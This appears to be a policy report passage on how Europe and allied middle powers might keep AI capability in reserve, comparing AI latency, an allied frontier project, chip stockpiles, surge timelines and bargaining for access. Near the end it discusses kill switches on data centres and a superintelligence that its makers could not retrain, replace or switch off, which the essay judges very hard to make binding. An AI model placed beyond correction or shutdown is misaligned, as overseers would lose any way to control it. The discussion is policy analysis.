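For a late entrant, how much the leader accelerates matters less than how much followers accelerate too. When the leader speeds up, followers keep their relative position only if their lag in months shrinks in proportion. Tests with unpublished tasks are the most reliable way to measure that lag.

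If the hardware-reinvestment loop were operating, the leader's share of the world's AI compute would keep rising, and its AI revenue would pay for a growing part of the expansion. Company accounts and data-centre construction would show this. Sytsma likewise recommends watching how fast deployment spreads, how much income goes into hardware and how much models improve through use. A government outside the leading countries can track construction and test public models without help. But it would need the developers' cooperation to learn whether their unreleased models are speeding up research, and the gap may already have widened by the time the effect shows in public models.

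## Proposals to keep AI capability in reserve

Several writers want governments to start building an AI equivalent of nuclear latency now, because a growing AI lead may become obvious only when it is too large to close. The most modest proposals call for permanent teams that adapt free models, and the most ambitious calls for a $500 billion project to build a frontier model from scratch.

### AI latency for Europe

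Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) base their proposal in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* directly on nuclear latency, with Japan as their main example. They want Europe to have "AI latency", the capacity to build or deploy a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to frontier AI. They think competing at the frontier would cost too much, and cite an estimate that a fully independent set of European digital technologies would take $300 billion and ten years. But they also think that if Europe only adopted foreign AI, it would have nothing to fall back on in a crisis.

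They would start with a coalition of willing countries, because they expect that an attempt to get all of Europe to agree would fail, as earlier ones have. Each member would need a national body that brings together people who know how to build and adapt open models, since the coalition would otherwise have nothing to coordinate. For France this might be Mistral, and for Germany the Sovereign Tech Agency, which is good at maintaining software. Britain could enlarge its AI Security Institute or its Incubator for AI.

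Under the plan, the coalition would run a permanent programme to distil the best open-weight models and adapt them repeatedly, as Singapore's government does with its SEA-LION models. It would invest in specialised datasets and in enough shared compute on its own territory for serious training. It would keep people in Europe who understand every stage of the work, from preparing data to deployment and safety. Member governments would buy some open-source systems and practise switching between suppliers, so that a ministry could replace its model in a crisis. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis.

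That agreement would set off a surge, in which the members expand the programme or build a full general-purpose model. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest triggers such as sudden export restrictions or a loss of access that affects critical sectors. They want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Without one, they fear, governments would argue during a crisis about whether it qualified as a crisis.

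The American suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, a month after the proposal was written, lasted less than three weeks and shows how hard such a trigger would be to design. A coalition that waited a month before acting would have done nothing, while one that acted at once might have started an expensive building project over a brief interruption. Two triggers would make more sense, an immediate one for switching to models the members already hold and a slower one for building something new.

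Ward-Jackson and McBride give no budget or deadline for the surge, so its speed is hard to judge. They say the reserve could survive quiet years because the engineers who adapt models for a crisis would otherwise be doing useful work for companies and ministries. Japan's electricity industry similarly paid for plants that also preserved a weapons option.

### Three larger designs

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) works out what it would take for allied democracies to own a frontier model. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia might join first. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he doubts they would reliably take part while they depend on American security guarantees. Members would hand over most of the money, staff and infrastructure they contribute at the start, so that a government could not take back its share if Washington persuaded it to leave. The project would work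 like a private company, with a senior official from each government to keep politics away from the engineers.

More than half of Leicht's $500 billion would go on about three million chips and the data centres to run them. Staff would cost around $65 billion, partly because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. He allows another $80 billion for cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters' support, which he admits is in effect a package of bribes. The rest would go towards buying companies such as Mistral, renting compute until the project's own was ready, and paying for power and foreign coding agents. He says his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot, though he trusts the order of magnitude.

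He thinks the project would produce its first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening. If things went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after starting. He doesn't expect any of this to happen, because no treasury is likely to risk so much on a technology it considers speculative.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. Their memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin School, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with researchers, data and some compute but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The proposal has no fixed list of members and no total budget. The memo projects that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest cluster of chips will cost about $21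 billion.

These figures are far lower than Leicht's, but each covers only a single run or cluster. A developer must also pay for experiments, failed attempts and several runs for each generation of models. The memo also cites forecasts of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. Its aim is to spend less than the leaders by finding better methods, as DeepSeek and Mistral did. Leicht would fund some work on new methods but not rely on it, because he thinks a developer with plenty of compute and talent would probably find them first.

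Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left long ago for American companies, so it measures how many the partnership could try to recruit. Abecassis and colleagues expected five large European data centres, each with over 100,000 chips, by 2027. Less than a year later, Brookings estimated that the first would open around mid-2028.

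A narrower proposal from Brookings would have Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that the most plausible European and national sources could now provide only tens of billions. Government purchases would make up some of the difference. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and binding orders from them could help companies raise money, as early orders from airlines did for Airbus.

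The coalition Brookings proposes could begin with a few governments and companies around Japan's Noetra project, which plans a general model around fiscal year 2028 and a model for robots around 2030. Brookings also suggests that members jointly stockpile advanced chips and keep open-weight models as a fallback, which is close to AI latency.

### How these reserves compare with a nuclear one

A usable nuclear option required working plants or material, skilled people, and a way to survive until the weapon was ready. The table compares the four AI designs with this kind of reserve in a state that has its own plants, like Japan.

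| | Nuclear hedge | AI latency | Allied frontier project | Bridge-power partnership | Industrial AI coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stock keep its value? | Yes, for decades | Partly: chips and models age | Only with constant spending | Only with constant spending | Partly: factory data last longer than chips |
| Does the target move? | No | Slowly, as users expect more | Yes, with the frontier | Yes, with the frontier | Partly, with competitors' products |
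| Does it work without foreign suppliers? | Yes, once the plants exist | Yes for models and chips already held, but not for expansion | No: American chips and, at first, coding agents | No: American chips | No: American chips |
| How long from decision to result? | Months to a few years | Perhaps days or weeks to switch models, over a year to build | About two years to a frontier model | No date given | First models around 2028 to 2030 |
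| Can others see it and stop it? | They often see it, but may need force to stop it | They can hardly stop models already in use, but can refuse new chips | They can see it and refuse chips | They can see it and refuse chips | They can see it and refuse chips |

AI latency comes closest to the nuclear hedge, but only in its most modest form, where a state switches to a model it already has. A surge that involves building a new frontier model has the same problems as the larger designs.

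The most serious of these is supply. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that getting enough computing power means, in practice, using American chips. Even China, which has spent heavily on its own chips, is well behind, and a European project would have to start with less than China has. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site.

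Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Outside researchers can therefore often spot a surge while the data centres are still being built. The United States could stop it by refusing export licences for the chips, without the kind of bombing it carried out in Iran.

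Washington could also punish members in unrelated fields. Leicht told Reed that it might impose tariffs or withhold intelligence, and that no clever AI policy could prevent this. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that warns partners in an American supply-chain initiative against joining "duplicative" ones that conflict with it. The draft does not name China, so its wording could cover a coalition of allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Still, American pressure ended South Korea's and Taiwan's nuclear programmes, and these AI projects would depend on American suppliers even more than those programmes did.

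### How quickly a stock of chips loses its value

A state could stockpile chips before a crisis, but Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google engineer's assessment that heat and electrical stress wear out heavily used chips within three years. Chips used less often might last longer, but they would still fall behind newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, a government that spent $1 billion on chips today could get the same performance for about $300 million in three years.

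Estimates of the economic life of chips vary. A calculation in Fortune (2026) puts it at about three years. In that calculation, an H100, Nvidia's standard chip of 2023, made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* rejects such short estimates because companies can use old training chips to run finished models. The large cloud companies assume six years in their accounts.

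Rental prices in 2026 supported the longer estimates. In August, UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reported that the hourly rent for an H100 had risen from just under $2 to nearly $3 since January. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later found a smaller rise of 35 percent and said that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The firm invests in AI, but the two reports rely on different data providers and both show rents rising.

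Rising rents reflect a shortage of compute, so an old chip can earn more even as it falls further behind new ones. This mostly helps AI latency, because old chips can still run a good-enough model. It doesn't help a project that wants parity, because the leaders keep adding compute. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a reserve that matched the largest site today would have about a sixth of the record capacity 18 months later.

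The shortage also makes it risky to rely on renting compute in an emergency, because a state that lost access to American models would be bidding against everyone else who had lost it. Storing chips in a warehouse would not be enough either. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling, networks and people who can run them.

Those people's knowledge also goes out of date. Leicht's project would rely on hiring from American companies, a practice he describes as more or less legal industrial espionage. He warns that this may stop working, because the companies increasingly keep their teams apart and let AI agents do work that once required people to share information. A state that waited several years to recruit might find fewer people who understood the whole process.

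### How long a training cluster takes to build

Large American AI data centers have taken from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to Epoch AI data reported in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives around two years for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The fastest project covered by Quartz (2026) is xAI's Colossus 2, which aimed to reach one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear power plant, in 12 months.

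These companies already had money, experience and suppliers. A late entrant might have none of these, so an 18-month surge is an optimistic assumption unless much of the preparation is already done. OpenAI's Stargate programme, which has the same $500 billion price as Leicht's project, still has time to finish by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. But OpenAI has pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Lordstown in Ohio has banned further data centres.

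The wait for electricity can affect a data centre's returns more than the price of electricity does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled these returns and found that getting a site running quickly mattered most, ahead of energy costs and tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime.

A government could prepare more cheaply by securing land, permits and a grid connection in advance and buying most of the chips only when it needed them. The site would not go out of date as chips do, and having it ready might shorten the surge by a year or more. But other users would want the unused electricity, and the empty building would be useless if the United States then refused to export the chips.

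### What happens during an 18-month surge

Suppose a coalition loses access to frontier AI and needs 18 months to build a cluster and train a model. Suppose also that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every four months. In 18 months it would double 4.5 times, which is about a 23-fold increase. If the leaders' best model could do an eight-hour task when the coalition started, their best model at the end could do a task of about 180 hours, or roughly a month's work.

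The length of task that frontier models can handle would grow 23-fold during the surge, so the coalition would finish that far behind if it only reproduced the best model from the day it lost access. It could narrow that gap by adopting new methods and distilling newer open models while it built. If it finished six months behind the leaders, their models could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its own could.

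The table shows how far the frontier moves for different surge times and rates of progress. The three-month surge time represents adapting an existing model, and the 24-month one represents Leicht's project.

| Length of surge | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 2-fold |
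| 18 months | 23-fold | 4.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 8-fold | 4-fold |

Slower progress helps a late entrant a great deal because the doublings compound. If the leaders agreed to halve their pace, from a doubling every four months to one every eight, the frontier would advance less than fivefold during an 18-month surge. If progress stopped for technical reasons, a late entrant would be aiming at a fixed target, like a state building a simple fission bomb.

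An agreement to pace AI development would help states that have fallen behind only if it let them keep advancing. A worldwide limit on the most capable models would hold the frontier in place while other states moved closer to it. But governments would probably enforce such a limit by controlling chips, and they might treat a surge by a state outside the leading group as a violation. The leaders might also slow only their public releases while they kept improving the models they use themselves, which would make a late entrant seem closer to the frontier than it was.

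The 23-fold movement also matters much less for fixed tasks, such as transcribing consultations.

### Continuity instead of parity

Ward-Jackson and McBride aim to "keep the lights on in a crisis", not to reach parity, so they can accept all of these calculations. Under their proposal, a hospital that lost access to its American model would switch to an older one and continue to treat patients. The state could decide later whether to build something better.

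This is a sensible aim for many public services, and Europe could achieve it with existing open-weight models. It would need enough chips in its own data centres to run them for every essential user, and staff who had already practised switching to them. Chatham House similarly recommends that governments reserve funds and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance. Such a reserve could have kept essential services running through the June suspension, when a two-year building project would not have helped.

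But the more successfully a country adopts frontier AI, the better its emergency model has to be to count as "good enough". If a ministry uses AI only to summarise letters today but has agents handling whole cases in three years, a model that can only summarise letters would no longer keep it running. The coalition would therefore have to update its models continually, which depends on somebody continuing to publish weights. Some licences also limit how the models can be used. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military applications.

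Leicht doubts that a second-best model is worth having. He argues that if the United States restricts frontier AI and that AI is vital, a model some months behind doesn't solve the problem. If access remains open, a country would do better to import the best models and spend its money on using them.

This objection works well against an expensive national developer meant to compete with the leaders. It is weaker against AI latency, because access can fail in less extreme ways. A supplier may cut a country off for three weeks, exclude only its armed forces, or threaten to raise prices. A country that can switch loses less in each case and can refuse bad terms more easily. Leicht himself sees some value in smaller domestic developers, which offer secure access for tasks that don't need frontier models and slightly reduce American leverage.

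But AI latency would leave a state's cyber defences months behind when a crisis made an attack more likely. The nuclear comparison is also misleading on deterrence, which Ward-Jackson and McBride say latency would provide. Europe's ability to run an older model would not make other governments fear what it might do next, as a state close to a bomb could. At most, it would make cutting Europe off less rewarding for the country that did so.

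### Bargaining for access

A state that cannot build its own frontier AI might instead make the leaders unwilling to withhold theirs. A newsletter essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, advises against building frontier models and suggests ways to secure access to American ones. Countries could host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed service, or invest in the companies once they sell shares to the public. Countries could also adopt AI so widely that the companies would lose a lot of revenue by cutting them off.

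The essay gives an economic reason why access might be enough. To make money from AI, a business also needs factories, workers, suppliers and customers who trust it, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies competed on price, much of the profit could go to the businesses that used their models.

None of these arrangements binds the American government. In June 2026, Anthropic had to obey the order to suspend foreign customers even though it wanted them. Wider adoption would also make a cut-off more damaging for the customer, who might give in before the supplier did. Chatham House wants states that align with a superpower to get written terms, including when it may suspend access. It warns that alignment "is not a hedge", because these states would depend entirely on the superpower remaining willing and able to supply them.

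Forethought wants US allies to have a credible alternative to relying on the United States, and thinks only China could provide one. The allies would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refused them access to frontier AI. Forethought accepts that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. The plan might also make allies dependent on China instead, and it would alarm governments that rely on American troops.

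### Chip-making equipment and physical industry

The best-known source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines capable of printing the most advanced chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in which the coalition would withhold raw materials, ASML's machines and, if South Korea or Japan joined, memory chips if Washington blocked chip sales to the allied project. Nvidia needs these supplies, so he hopes it would lobby Washington to let the sales continue.

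In *The Future's Not Set*, his reply to Leicht, Ward-Jackson proposes that a coalition first bargain for access to American models, using as leverage its Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. If the bargaining failed, the same coalition could build its own model. Bargaining first would be much cheaper than starting by building a model, although Washington could break up a coalition formed for either purpose by offering individual members a better deal.

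He admits ASML has so far given Europe almost no leverage over American export controls. The United States could always respond in security, finance or trade, where it is stronger, and ASML has only attracted more American pressure. He hopes a coalition would do better than one country, but nobody has tested this. Brookings advises against using supplies as a weapon, because that would invite the confrontation its plan is meant to avoid.

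The two sides' threats would also work at different speeds. An American order can switch off a model in an evening. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, American companies would still have the chips already in their data centres, and a chip shortage would develop over months or years. A country whose hospitals and banks had just lost their AI might not be able to wait that long.

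Factories, robots, batteries and laboratories may give their owners more durable leverage. Leicht told Reed that even if AI discovers a treatment for cancer, somebody has to test and manufacture it. Countries that are good at this would have something the countries leading in AI need, at least until those countries build their own factories. Leicht expects the United States to have an incentive to do that.

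### Data centres as a pledge

Forethought's most drastic suggestion is that allies demand kill switches on American data centres. The allies would keep supplying chips, and the United States would keep giving them access to frontier AI. If the United States broke the agreement once it had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the allies could destroy the data centres. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and presents it as an option for a much later stage. A related proposal would put the data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space.

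The United States would agree to the vulnerability in advance, much like handing over a hostage, to show that it meant to keep its promise. The allies would no longer have to trust the intentions of whichever president was in office.

But the allies would have to be willing to attack the infrastructure of a nuclear-armed country that many of them depend on for defence, and Washington might doubt that they would do so over a loss of AI access. It might also secretly remove the switches, or use its AI to defend against them. A hacker who gained control of the switches could cause the disaster they were meant to prevent. A milder version would host some of the data centres on allied territory, where the local government could cut the power without attacking the United States. That would be easier to agree on, but the developer could keep copies of its models at home and run them there.

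### Whether leverage survives a growing gap

All this bargaining assumes that the leaders still need something from everyone else. Forethought concedes in its essay that the longer middle powers wait to make their final demands, the less leverage they will have, because the United States will be further ahead economically and militarily. Better AI might help American companies design substitutes for foreign machines or automate the industries they now rely on. Withholding supplies could slow this, but in Sytsma's simulations even strong restrictions on chips usually failed once the leader's technology reinforced itself.

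If allies are going to lose their leverage, the essay proposes that they first use it to demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack or dominate them. They could then fall far behind economically and still be safe. But the author thinks the promise would be very hard to make binding. The United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to a machine. The allies would also have to verify that no group of people or other AI systems could ever overpower it.

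If the gap grows slowly, the leverage could last for decades, since chip-making depends on equipment and skills that took a long time to develop. A government cannot be sure of this in advance, so it has reason to bargain while its suppliers are still indispensable. It would also do better to ask for things it can keep than for promises of future access. A foreign government could not suddenly cut off access to chips in domestic data centres or to the weights of a recent model, though both would lose value every year.
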